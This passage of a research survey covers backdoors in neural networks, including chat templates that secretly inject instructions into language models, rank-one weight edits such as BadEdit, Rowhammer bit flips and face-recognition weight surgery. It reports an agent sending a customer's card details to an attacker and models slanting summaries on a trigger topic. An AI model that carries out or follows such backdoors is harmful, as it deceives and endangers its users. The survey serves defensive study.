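| Checkerboard | 82% | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| Random pattern | 85% | 89% | 96% | 82% |
| Watermark | 96% | 92% | 98% | 81% |

The handcrafted backdoors therefore don't seem reliably harder to remove than poisoned ones, though a backdoor that still works 81% of the time can do harm.

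Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) got a much worse result for the attacker in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They put both kinds of backdoor into a model that reads German traffic signs, then fine-tuned it on Belgian signs. The poisoned backdoor faded slowly, while the handcrafted one was gone after a single pass through the data. One possible reason is that the Belgian images activated units that the German ones had left at zero, so fine-tuning could change those units' weights. The team's version of the handcrafted attack may also have been weaker. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, it cut clean accuracy from 81.4% to 77.0%, a larger loss than Hong and colleagues reported. An attacker who doesn't know what data the buyer will use for fine-tuning probably can't count on a handcrafted backdoor surviving.

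### The claim that no general defence can exist

Hong and colleagues found that their backdoors also escaped detectors designed for poisoning. They argue that no defence will ever stop all handcrafted backdoors, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. They compare the buyer of a model to a firm that orders a program from a contractor and receives only the machine instructions, without the readable source code. Tools can recognise known malicious code in such a program, but no tool can find every new backdoor.

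The argument rests partly on how much freedom the attacker has. Someone with weight access can change millions or billions of numbers by any amount, while someone who alters an image to fool a model can change perhaps a thousand pixels by a few percent each. Researchers have developed defences that provably work within the limits on image changes. Hong and colleagues also cite results showing that verifying a property of a network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For some networks that process their inputs in a loop, no method can answer every such question.

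These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Hong and colleagues draw. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a defender may only have to deal with the backdoors that attackers actually build. The impossibility result applies to networks that can run indefinitely, whereas an image classifier performs a fixed number of steps on an image of fixed size. A defender could therefore, in principle, determine whether a classifier has a backdoor by checking every possible image, though this would take far too long in practice. Hong and colleagues accept that for any single backdoored network, some defence could detect the backdoor. They believe that no single defence works against all such networks, but they do not prove it.

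Defenders can also benefit from acting after the attacker, because they can test downloaded copies of a model with newer detectors. An attacker can adapt to the detectors that exist when the model is published, but can't change copies that people have already downloaded. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent detectors catch a later backdoor of this type, which its designers had built to leave few traces in the weights and had shown to work against earlier defences.

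The comparison with compiled software holds only in part. Random changes usually break a compiled program, but a network still works after its owner prunes, fine-tunes or slightly alters it. An owner can therefore weaken a backdoor without finding it, although the CIFAR-10 results show that this may not be enough. Checking the delivered file is harder for a model's buyer, however. Someone who has a program's source code can compile it again and compare the result with the delivered file, but repeating a training run doesn't usually give the same weights, because the hardware introduces small random differences. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest that contractors supply a mathematical proof that they trained the model as agreed.

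### Small changes spread over many weights

A handcrafted backdoor changes some weights considerably, but an attacker can also change a large number of weights by tiny amounts. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel, Kumar and colleagues (2020) further trained a finished model to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger was present and to match the original model's answers otherwise. After each training step, they pulled back any weight that had moved further from its original value than a set limit.

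One of their models classified film reviews as positive or negative with 80.8% accuracy. When each weight could change by at most 0.01, the altered model called 99.2% of triggered reviews positive, and its clean accuracy fell to 77.6%. The weights as a whole had changed by about 2% of their original size. With a limit of 0.1, the model called all triggered reviews positive, and its clean accuracy was 79.8%. The attack failed with a limit of 0.001. The model called only 54% of triggered reviews positive, about what a model without a backdoor would do if half the reviews were positive.

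Garg and colleagues point out that rounding a model's weights for different hardware can also produce small differences of this kind. A defender who finds them in a copy can't conclude from their size alone that anyone tampered with it.

This attack is more demanding than the handcrafted one because the attacker needs the training data as well as the weights. It is also more like poisoning than it looks, because the trigger rule enters the model through labelled examples. Kaneko's theorem should therefore apply, and the attack cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

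### Changing one bit in memory

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. In the usual 32-bit format, some bits record the number's scale and others its digits. Flipping one of the scale bits can turn 0.75 into 1.5. Flipping the largest scale bit would turn 0.75 into a number with 39 digits and wreck the model. Flipping most of the digit bits hardly changes the weight.

An attacker can flip bits in a model's weights in memory without touching the model's file. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. If a model is running on the same machine, some of those bits may belong to its weights. A check of the file on disk will not reveal the change.

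The earliest work looked for backdoors that needed only a few such changes. Targeted Bit Trojan (Rakin, He and Fan, 2020) searched for a small number of weights that would create a backdoor if their values rose sharply. Such simulations assumed that an attacker could flip any bit the search selected. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) carried out the first complete attack on real hardware. They had to design it for memory in which vulnerable cells are rare, scattered and different on every device.

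*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of bit flips needed from tens or even hundreds to one. In its attack, OneFlip, the attacker first chooses a weight that a single flip would enlarge by a useful amount, then designs a trigger that sends a strong signal through that weight. This reverses the usual order, in which the attacker picks a trigger and then looks for bits to match. Across four image datasets, OneFlip had an average success rate of 99.6% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. It works on full-precision models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, also from 2025, describes a one-bit attack on quantized models.

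These success rates are poor evidence of how often an attacker could flip the right bit. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and a backdoor that works on one machine may fail completely on another. Rowhammer can also flip bits that the attacker did not choose, and *ROBBIN* criticises earlier attacks for ignoring these extra flips. To deal with this, the attacker in *BridgeHammer* (2026) first maps which bits flip reliably on a particular device, then builds a backdoor out of those flips.

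The attacker needs to know the model's weights, which is easy with an open model, and must have a program running on the victim's computer. That computer's memory must also be vulnerable, and the attacker may have to study the particular device in advance. This kind of attack seems more plausible against one valuable system than against everyone who downloads a model.

### Splitting the backdoor between the model and the chip

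HAMLOCK, an attack described by Amgain and colleagues, puts part of the backdoor in the weights and the rest in the chip that runs the model. The attacker alters up to three units so that they produce unusually high activations when the trigger is present, but doesn't connect them to the target answer. A small circuit added to the chip monitors those units, and when their activations are high enough, a second circuit raises the target answer's score.

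On ordinary hardware, the altered model classifies triggered images correctly. In tests on four image datasets, it gave the target answer for 100% of triggered images when run with the extra circuits and at most 0.6% without them. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points on handwritten digits and 2.6 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

Searching the weights will not reveal a path from the trigger to the wrong answer, because that path runs through the chip. Testing the finished device could expose the backdoor, since all of it is present there, but the tester would still have to find the trigger. Amgain and colleagues estimate that the circuits add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. They argue that hardware tests would miss such a small addition, but they did not run any.

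The attacker needs access to the weights and must also control the chip's design, its manufacture, or the software that prepares the model for the chip. Amgain and colleagues limit the threat to specialised chips in small devices and exclude the general-purpose processors that run most large models. A manufacturer that installs a customer's model on a custom chip could still carry out the whole attack, because it has access to both the weights and the hardware.

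### Backdoors in the architecture

Every backdoor described so far depends on particular weights, so it disappears if the buyer discards them and trains the same architecture from scratch. Bober-Irizar and colleagues asked whether an attacker could instead put a backdoor in the architecture, where it would survive retraining.

The four-pixel trigger shows how this can work. Call the pixels p₁ to p₄, and suppose the architecture includes a step that computes

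d = (p₁ × (1 − p₂) × p₃ × (1 − p₄))¹⁰

For the trigger (1, 0, 1, 0), d is 1. For the ordinary image (0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), the product in brackets is about 0.4, and the tenth power reduces it to about 0.0001. A last step multiplies every answer's score by 1 − d. This hardly changes the scores for an ordinary image, but the trigger sets every score to zero, so the network's answer no longer depends on the image.

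The formula for d contains no weights, so training can't change it. Even training on triggered images with correct labels wouldn't remove the backdoor. No change to the weights reduces the error on those images, because their scores are zero whatever the weights are.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a backdoor into a model's architecture that responds to a small checkerboard. They added a direct connection from the input image to a late layer, with fixed operations that produce a large number when the checkerboard is present and a small one otherwise. To compare it with a poisoned backdoor and a handcrafted one, they discarded all the weights and retrained each architecture on photographs of celebrities. The poisoned and handcrafted backdoors disappeared. With the architectural backdoor, the checkerboard still cut accuracy to the level of random guessing, and in their example the model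 identified everyone as Will Smith.

This first version could make the model wrong but could not choose which wrong answer it gave, it recognised only one kind of pattern, and it slightly lowered clean accuracy. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed all three limits. They built logical operations out of standard components that have no weights, and combined them to detect any pattern they chose. A random search found 1,067 ways to build one basic logical operation from four standard components, so a defender cannot simply look for one construction.

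Researchers have described 12 types of architectural backdoor and proved that such backdoors can survive any amount of retraining. On CIFAR-10, all 12 had a 100% success rate and didn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Half needed nine or fewer extra lines of code. Most slowed the model by only a few percent, though one made it more than a hundred times slower.

Langford and colleagues also trained each architecture with and without its backdoor, using the same random numbers. The weights were identical to the last bit, because the detector never activated during training. Inspecting the weights therefore can't reveal such a backdoor, so a defender has to examine the architecture.

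People often miss backdoors when they read a model's code. In a small study, 11 machine learning students and researchers read the code of several models and identified the backdoor as suspicious 37% of the time. When they chose between two models without knowing that backdoors were involved, they preferred the backdoored one in a third of cases, mostly because of coding style and familiarity. The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Langford and colleagues also found that language models did better than the participants.

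Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest an automated check that rejects any architecture with a direct connection from input to output that bypasses the trained layers. This would catch their own design but probably not all later ones, some of which corrupt the image at the start and let the damage travel through the ordinary layers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that no widely used benchmark contains labelled examples of such backdoors, which makes it hard to measure how well any detector performs.

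The attacker has to get the victim to use an altered architecture, but doesn't need the victim's data or any control over training. Langford and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to avoid a licence plate reader on a private road. The driver publishes an altered model that misreads any plate with a certain sticker beside it, and the road's owner downloads it and fine-tunes it on local images. Other altered architectures can leak one user's data to another. A buyer can avoid these attacks by taking the architecture from a trusted source and loading only the weights from the untrusted one, but the weights could still contain a backdoor.

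### Backdoors in a chat template

An even simpler way to backdoor a language model is through its chat template. This short program arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, with markers to show who wrote each part. It runs every time someone uses the model, and GGUF files store it with the weights.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a condition of fewer than ten lines to a model's chat template. If the user's message contains a certain phrase, the template inserts a hidden instruction above the conversation, in the position that models treat as most authoritative. Otherwise the template's output is unchanged. The model follows the hidden instruction because developers trained it to follow instructions, so models that are better at following instructions may also be more vulnerable.

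The team tested 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the hidden instruction asked for answers that were plausible but wrong. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger present and barely changed without it. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. Filters that check the user's message don't help, since the message itself is harmless.

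The consequences are more serious for agents. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent was shopping at a mock store, and the trigger was wording that appears on any checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker, then completed the purchase normally. It did not send them in any of the three trials that did not reach the checkout. On a broader set of agent tasks, two models followed the hidden instruction in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. A third followed it in only 19%, which Fogel and colleagues attribute mainly to the model focusing on the user's task or running out of space while reasoning, rather than to any resistance to the attack.

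This attack requires fewer resources and less knowledge than any other described here. The attacker downloads a model, edits some text in the file and uploads it again, without needing training data, computing power or an understanding of the weights. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans, but the attacker still has to persuade people to download the copy.

A backdoor in the template is also one of the easier ones to remove, because the template is readable text and the user can replace it with the original developer's version. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, so the site could plausibly compare every upload with a list of known templates.

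## Making a face recognition system fail for chosen people

Most of the triggers described so far must be added to an input, but in face recognition the trigger can be a person's own face. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, showed how to alter a model so that it fails for people the attacker has selected and works normally for almost everyone else. The selected people don't have to wear or do anything unusual. The attacker only has to multiply the weights of the model's last layer by a matrix computed from photos of the target, which requires no training.

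### How a system compares two faces

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't suit a border gate or a street camera, where most people were not in the training data. Modern systems therefore turn each photo into a vector, a list of numbers, and compare the vectors of two photos. FaceNet, the model that Zehavi and colleagues attacked, reduces a photo of 76,800 numbers to a vector of 512.

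A vector can be pictured as an arrow from a fixed origin. The comparison ignores the arrows' lengths and depends only on the angle between them. A common measure is cosine similarity: multiply the two vectors together number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is above a threshold, the system reports a match. (FaceNet uses a distance that amounts to the same thing.)

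Training makes the vectors for photos of the same person point in nearly the same direction and moves the vectors for different people apart. A 512-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other, which is why the method also works for new faces.

### The two backdoors

The first backdoor, which Zehavi and colleagues call Shattered Class, stops the system from matching two photos of a chosen person. Someone on a watch list could walk past a camera unrecognised, and investigators could not automatically link sightings of that person on different streets. The person would also fail a check against their own passport, so this backdoor is more useful for avoiding surveillance than for crossing a border.

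The second, Merged Classes, makes photos of two chosen people match each other. One of them could then travel on the other's passport, or use a sighting of the other as an alibi.

Zehavi and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the model's weights, but only in the last layer and without adding units to it. The attacker has photos of the targets but of nobody else, and doesn't know the threshold or whose photos the operator will store. These limits fit someone who re-uploads the altered model and passes it off as a fine-tuned version. Developers often fine-tune only the last layer, so a change confined to it would not look odd.

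### Removing one direction

Suppose that vectors have three numbers instead of 512, and that one person's photos cluster around the direction (1, 0, 0). Two of the photos give the vectors (0.97, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.97, −0.1, 0.2). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 0.94 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.94. Both vectors have a length just under 1, so their cosine similarity is about 0.95. If the threshold is 0.7, for example, the photos match.

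Setting the first number to zero in every vector the model produces changes the two photos' vectors to (0, 0.2, 0.1) and (0, −0.1, 0.2). The products of the remaining numbers are −0.02 and 0.02, so the similarity is 0 and the photos no longer match. The first number held nearly everything the two photos had in common, and the other two mostly reflect variation between photos. The new vectors are short, but this doesn't affect the result because the comparison ignores length.

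The change barely affects the similarity between photos of other people. If two photos of someone else give (0.1, 0.98, 0.15) and (0, 0.97, 0.25), their similarity is 0.99 both before and after.

In a real model, a person's photos rarely line up with a single coordinate. The attacker runs photos of the target through the model and averages the vectors to find the direction x at the centre of the cone, scaled to length 1. The altered model then has to replace each vector v with

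v − (v · x)x

where v · x is the sum of the products of v and x, and measures how far v extends in the direction x. Zehavi and colleagues carry this out by rotating the space until x lies along the first coordinate, setting that coordinate to zero, and rotating back. The example above is the same operation without the rotations.

All of this is a single matrix multiplication. The last layer of such a model is usually a matrix multiplication too, and two in a row are equivalent to one, so the attacker can replace the layer's weights with the product of the two matrices. The layer keeps its size, so the model's architecture doesn't change. This backdoor works by removing the direction that the target's photos share, so unlike the handcrafted backdoors, it has no unit that detects the trigger.

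Everyone else's vectors also lose that direction, but this has little effect because it is one of 512. The cosine distance between two typical vectors (1 minus their cosine similarity) grows by about 0.2%.

### Merging two people

To merge two people, the attacker removes the direction that separates them, which is the difference between the centres of their cones. Suppose the centres are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing this direction replaces the first two numbers of every vector with their average, so both centres move to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

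A photo of the first person at (1, 0, 0.2) and one of the second at (0, 1, −0.2) start with a similarity of −0.04. Merging moves them to (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.2), which raises their similarity to 0.85, but this may still be too low. The arrows are now shorter, while the third number, which reflects variation between photos, is unchanged, so the merged cone is wider than the original two. Zehavi and colleagues correct for this by stretching the space along the merged cone's direction, here by a factor of about 1.4. That raises the similarity to 0.92, the same as between two photos of the first person, (1, 0, 0.2) and (1, 0, −0.2), in the original model.

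### How well it worked

Zehavi and colleagues tested the attack on two versions of FaceNet, trained on different photo collections. They measured accuracy for other people on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photos, half of which show the same person. They also used SLLFW, a harder version in which the non-matching pairs show people who look alike. For each combination of model and test set, they ran 100 attacks on randomly chosen people, using nine-tenths of each target's photos to compute the edit and the rest to test it.

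| Training photos | Test set | Accuracy before the attack | Shattered: pairs that fail to match | Merged: pairs that falsely match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 99.53% | 67.52% |

Accuracy for other people never fell by more than 0.19 percentage points. The merging attack did much worse on SLLFW because the researchers set a separate threshold for each test set, and telling lookalikes apart requires a stricter one. An operator could choose a strict threshold to make merging harder, but this makes shattering slightly easier.

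They then chose ten celebrities whom they expected the model to recognise easily, and shattered each one in a separate copy of the model. Between 97.02% and 98.31% of photo pairs failed to match, depending on the celebrity. Accuracy for other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points for seven of the ten, and by at most 0.10 for the other three. On LFW, 0.05 percentage points is three pairs out of 6,000, so a buyer who ran the standard test would see nothing wrong.

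Merging worked even on people who look nothing alike. After the edit, the model matched photos of Morgan Freeman to photos of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time. For three other dissimilar pairs, including Rihanna and Jeff Bezos, the rate was at least 98.14%. The closest earlier attack on weights, by Dumford and Scheirer in 2020, searched for useful changes by trial and error. Zehavi and colleagues put its average success rate at about 37%.

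These rates are for single comparisons, so they apply directly to a passport check, which uses one photo. A shattered person still matches about one in fifty photos of themselves, so a system that compared them with 20 of their photos on a watch list would recognize them roughly a third of the time if the comparisons were independent.

### Several backdoors in one model

Zehavi and colleagues shattered all ten celebrities in the same model, one after another. Each celebrity's failure rate was no more than 1.01 points lower than when theirs was the only backdoor, and the lowest rate was 96.39%. Accuracy for other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Four merged pairs also coexisted in one model, and no pair lost more than 0.56 points.

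The backdoors hardly interfere with each other because different people's cones are almost at right angles, so removing one person's direction leaves the others nearly intact. Several attackers could therefore install backdoors at different times without knowing about each other, each treating the model as if it were clean. Zehavi and colleagues expect poisoned backdoors to be less durable when attackers act in sequence, since a network that trains on new data tends to forget what it learned earlier.

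The number of targets has a practical limit well below 512. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP: Identifying Weight Surgery Attacks in Siamese Networks*, merged 40 pairs of people in one FaceNet model, and accuracy for everyone else dropped from 99.8% to 89.8%. Shattering 40 people lowered that accuracy by only about 3 points, but with many more targets the shattered photos began to match again. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would target only a few people.

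### Newer face models

FaceNet dates from 2015. The attack assumes that face vectors spread out over all the available dimensions. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors in several leading pretrained systems lie close to a space with fewer dimensions, and that the attack works less well on these systems. They call this a weak defence because they also found a way around it.

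*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of editing only the last layer to ordinary image classifiers. The attacker retrains that layer on the model's full training data and has to craft the triggered images, so the attack lacks the original's simplicity and natural trigger.

### Why searching for a trigger finds nothing

Many defences are designed for backdoors with artificial triggers. Trigger inversion, for example, typically looks for a small pattern that works on many different images, which this backdoor doesn't have. Filters that look for suspicious patches in incoming photos don't help either, because the photos are ordinary. Zehavi and colleagues infer this from how the defences work and did not test them on their models.

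Testing for the backdoor is easy if the defender knows whom to test. Two photos of a shattered person are usually enough to reveal the problem, and an operator with several photos of everyone in a database could check every person in it. Merged pairs are harder to find because 1,000 people form 499,500 possible pairs. Neither test covers people whose photos the operator doesn't have, which at a border includes most travellers.

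### Why poisoning has trouble reaching the same target

A poisoner can attack a classifier with a fixed list of people by labeling photos of one person with another's name. A system that compares vectors has no label for someone who was not in its training data, so the poisoner would have to influence the vectors the model produces for future photos. Zehavi and colleagues knew of only one poisoning attack on such systems, and it required control over the stored photos, which often come from a passport or a government database.

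Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that attacks designed for fixed lists of people work on basic classifiers but perform poorly on systems that must handle new faces. They designed a new loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, to install a backdoor in these systems. An attacker who can only add photos to a dataset can't change the loss function.

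Later work shows that poisoning alone can sometimes be enough, at least with an artificial trigger. In *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to 5% of the training photos and labelled them all as the same person. Up to 100% of pairs of different people then matched if both wore the trigger. To exploit this, an accomplice has to enrol while wearing the trigger, and the attacker then has to wear it too. The success rate never exceeded 15.2% when a person wearing the trigger tried to match someone who had enrolled without it.

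A visible trigger also has to get past the rest of the system. In one complete system that Le Roux and colleagues tested, the check for fake faces let through only about 20% of faces with a patch-like trigger. When a person's own bare face triggers the backdoor, there is no added patch for that check to detect.

Poisoning can target a particular pair of people. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) poisoned FaceNet models so that one chosen person would pass as another only when a pattern was added to the photo. A large checkerboard worked 98.7% of the time on average. A small square worked 39% of the time on average, but its success rate varied widely between models.

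Poisoning might still be able to make a system fail on ordinary photos of a chosen person. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule it out, since a rule based on one person's face is easy to learn. But it would be difficult in practice, because the poisoner would probably have to get many mislabelled photos of the target into somebody else's dataset, then hope that training placed the target's vectors where the poisoner wanted them.

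### Checks that don't need a trigger

Zehavi and colleagues propose checking for backdoors by computing the rank of the last layer's matrix, the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. For FaceNet the rank should be 512, because the noise of training makes it very unlikely that a direction is missing. Each backdoor removes one direction, which lowers the rank by one. They also devise a version of the attack that this check does not detect.

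Comparing file hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, is less informative. A hash would show that the model differs from the original, but every honestly fine-tuned copy differs too. Khan and colleagues add that a hash can't show whom the attacker targeted.

Their own defence relies on the attack leaving the earlier layers intact. For each pair of photos, it estimates how likely they are to show different people, once from the last layer and once from an earlier layer, and raises an alarm if the two estimates disagree strongly. The defender needs only 64 pairs of photos of the same person and 64 of different people to calibrate the estimates, and doesn't need a reference model.

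Khan and colleagues tested this defence on 1,000 models with one merged pair each and 1,000 models with four shattered people each. At a threshold that gave a false alarm for one honest pair in 1,000, it caught 95.6% of comparisons between merged people and 92.0% of comparisons between photos of a shattered person. An airport that made 10,000 comparisons a day would have about ten false alarms. The defence works less well when the merged people look alike, because the earlier layer may confuse them too. Khan and colleagues tested it only on FaceNet, and an attacker willing to alter the earlier layers might defeat it.

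A second model can also be used to check the first. Unnervik and colleagues run two independently trained models side by side, convert one model's vectors into the other's format, and distrust the result when the two disagree about a photo. An attacker would need to put the same backdoor in both models to get past this check. Unnervik and colleagues tested the method on poisoned models with visible triggers, so how well it would detect an edit to the last layer is unknown.

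## Editing a language model for a chosen trigger, task or group

The attack on face recognition changed a single matrix. A similar change inside a language model can replace the output for one chosen input while barely affecting the outputs for most others. Researchers first developed such edits to correct facts in a trained model, and attackers can use the same mathematics to install a backdoor.

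### A layer as a store of keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes the vector at each position separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes the results through a set of units, and multiplies the units' activations by a second matrix.

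*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier research in treating the second matrix as a store of facts. Its input activations act as a key, which represents what the text is about. Its output vector is the value, which makes certain next words more likely. In the paper's example, the key represents "CEO of Apple" and the value leads the model to predict "Tim Cook".

Call the matrix W and the key k, so that the layer's normal output is Wk. To make the layer return a different value v for that key, the editor replaces W with

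W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the output the editor wants for k and the layer's current output. The rest of the formula measures how much of any input lies along k and adds that share of the gap to the output. This is a rank-one edit, meaning it can move outputs only along the direction of v − Wk.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and the editor wants the key k = (0, 1) to give (3, 1). The gap between the desired and current outputs is (3, 1) − (0, 1) = (3, 0), and kᵀk is 1. The new matrix has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and it turns (0, 1) into (3, 1). The input (1, 0) is at right angles to the key and still gives (1, 0). But the input (1, 0.1) contains a tenth of the key, so its output shifts by a tenth of the gap, from (1, 0.1) to (1.3, 0.1).

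This overlap causes side effects. The keys for different pieces of text are rarely exactly at right angles, so an edit meant for one key also changes the output for others. An editor can choose which inputs are affected. If ordinary text often produces (1, 0.1) and hardly ever (1, 0), a better matrix has the rows (0.7, 3) and (0, 1). It still turns (0, 1) into (3, 1) and leaves (1, 0.1) unchanged, but it turns (1, 0) into (0.7, 0). The formula in *BadEdit* applies this principle by including an estimate of the keys that the layer usually receives and favouring changes that have little effect on them.

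In 2023 the company Mithril Security used rank-one editing to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, repeat a chosen falsehood, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues recount in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026).

### From one fact to a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to edit into a model than a fact because a fact's key is fairly stable, while a trigger word can appear in any sentence and its key varies with the words around it. Li and colleagues therefore inserted the trigger into 15 sample texts, took a key from each, and edited a few layers so that all the keys led to the payload. They used the same 15 texts without the trigger to preserve the model's normal answers.

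They compared this with poisoning on GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the payload was the answer "negative". To poison the model, they fine-tuned all of it on clean and triggered reviews. They also measured how much performance dropped on an unrelated task, answering questions about a passage.

| Method | Sample texts | Attack success rate | Loss on the unrelated task | Time |
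|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 15 | 73.65% | 25% | 200 seconds |
| Poisoning | 150 | 89.49% | 27% | 12 minutes |
| Poisoning | 1,500 | 97.37% | 26% | 30 minutes |
| Poisoning | 67,349 | 99.37% | 29% | 2.2 hours |
| Weight edit | 15 | 100% | 0.4% | 120 seconds |

The drop in performance on the unrelated task hardly depends on the number of poisoned texts. Fine-tuning a model only on film reviews tends to make it forget other things, so clean reviews would probably cause some of the drop too. A more careful poisoner could mix in other material to limit the forgetting. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much poisoning has to harm the model, but it does show how little data the edit needs.

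The edit changed about 31 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights. Editing GPT-J took 380 seconds. Across both models and four tasks, the attack success rate was at least 96% when prompts included no worked examples. Besides film reviews, the tasks were sorting news articles by topic, answering with a fixed false fact, and responding negatively whatever the subject.

The backdoor also largely survived fine-tuning on the full set of clean film reviews. The attack success rate afterwards was 100% on GPT2-XL and 89% on GPT-J. For the news task, the rates were 99.9% and 85%. The trigger was a rare string that almost never appears in clean text, and a backdoor triggered by common words might not survive fine-tuning as well.

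Zeng and colleagues say that later researchers extended this kind of edit to triggers that are whole concepts, and to payloads that are longer passages of text or that make a model comply with harmful requests. They also say that the attacker loses exact control over the wording as the payload gets longer.

### One task, however the user asks for it

Other studies have tried to aim a backdoor at one task, one topic or one group of users. In all of those described here, the attacker had full access to the weights but changed them by training the model instead of editing them directly.

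Early classifiers did one task and took inputs in one format, whereas a language model can do many tasks, and users often specify the one they want by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. An attacker who wants to corrupt one task can't know how each user will word it. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) set out to build a backdoor that would work for any reasonable wording of the target task and leave all other tasks unaffected.

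They fine-tuned three models on clean and triggered examples of a single task, all in one prompt format, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. They then tested the models with wordings not used in training. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Target task | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 48% | 99% | 100% |
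| News articles: topic | 62% | 90% | 59% |
| Questions: type of answer | 59% | 37% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia entries: subject | 2% | 9% | 81% |

The largest model was the most vulnerable on three of the four tasks. With the film review backdoor, its attack success rate was above 90% for all 12 new prompt wordings the team tried. The wordings that gave the best clean accuracy also tended to give the highest attack success rate, so a user who searches for the best prompt is likely to make the backdoor more reliable.

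Inserting the film review backdoor into the largest model also made it worse at other tasks. Its accuracy on news topics fell from 82% to 60%, and its score on a standard measure of German-to-English translation fell from 28.5 to 11.8. A buyer who tested translation would notice that something was wrong but would not know the cause.

Anyone with the weights could also remove these backdoors easily. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on general text for 500 steps, compared with 400,000 steps in its original training. The attack success rate fell from 97% to 13% with web text and to 6% with published books, which is about the level of a model without the backdoor. With Wikipedia articles it fell only to 37%. Longer training by the attacker did not make the backdoor harder to remove. The edits in *BadEdit* survived fine-tuning better, but that fine-tuning used labelled examples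 of one task instead of general text, so the two results don't show which method is more durable.

### One topic

Attackers who want to influence opinion can use a person, company or issue as the trigger.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained news summarisation models to slant their summaries whenever an article contained a chosen name. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the attacker can make the model produce a flattering or hostile one, whereas a backdoored classifier gives a wrong answer that somebody can check. For an article about former mining towns in Scotland, the model with a positive slant wrote of "a strong sense of optimism about the future", while the one with a negative slant wrote that people were disappointed by a lack of progress.

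Installing this payload by poisoning is difficult because the attacker needs examples of it, and nobody has written thousands of flattering summaries of articles about a new politician. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided the need for examples by connecting the summariser to a second model that rates how positive a text is. They trained the summariser to score well on the usual measure of summary quality and, when the name was present, on the second model's rating too. This requires control of the training process, but once the attacker has one slanted model, they can use it to generate the summaries needed to poison someone else's training data.

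On BBC articles, the second model rated 41% of the original summariser's output as positive. With the backdoor, this rose to 65% when the name was present and stayed at 40% when it was not. The overlap with summaries written by people, the usual measure of quality, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The share of positive summaries rose by 23.5 percentage points for chat conversations, but by only 2.5 for a large collection from 38 news publishers. These models had just 140 million parameters, and the backdoor made positive summaries more likely but did not guarantee them.

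More recently, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models with whole topics as triggers in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison any amount of the fine-tuning data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to answer questions about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI with a negative or positive bias. Another AI model then rated how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1.

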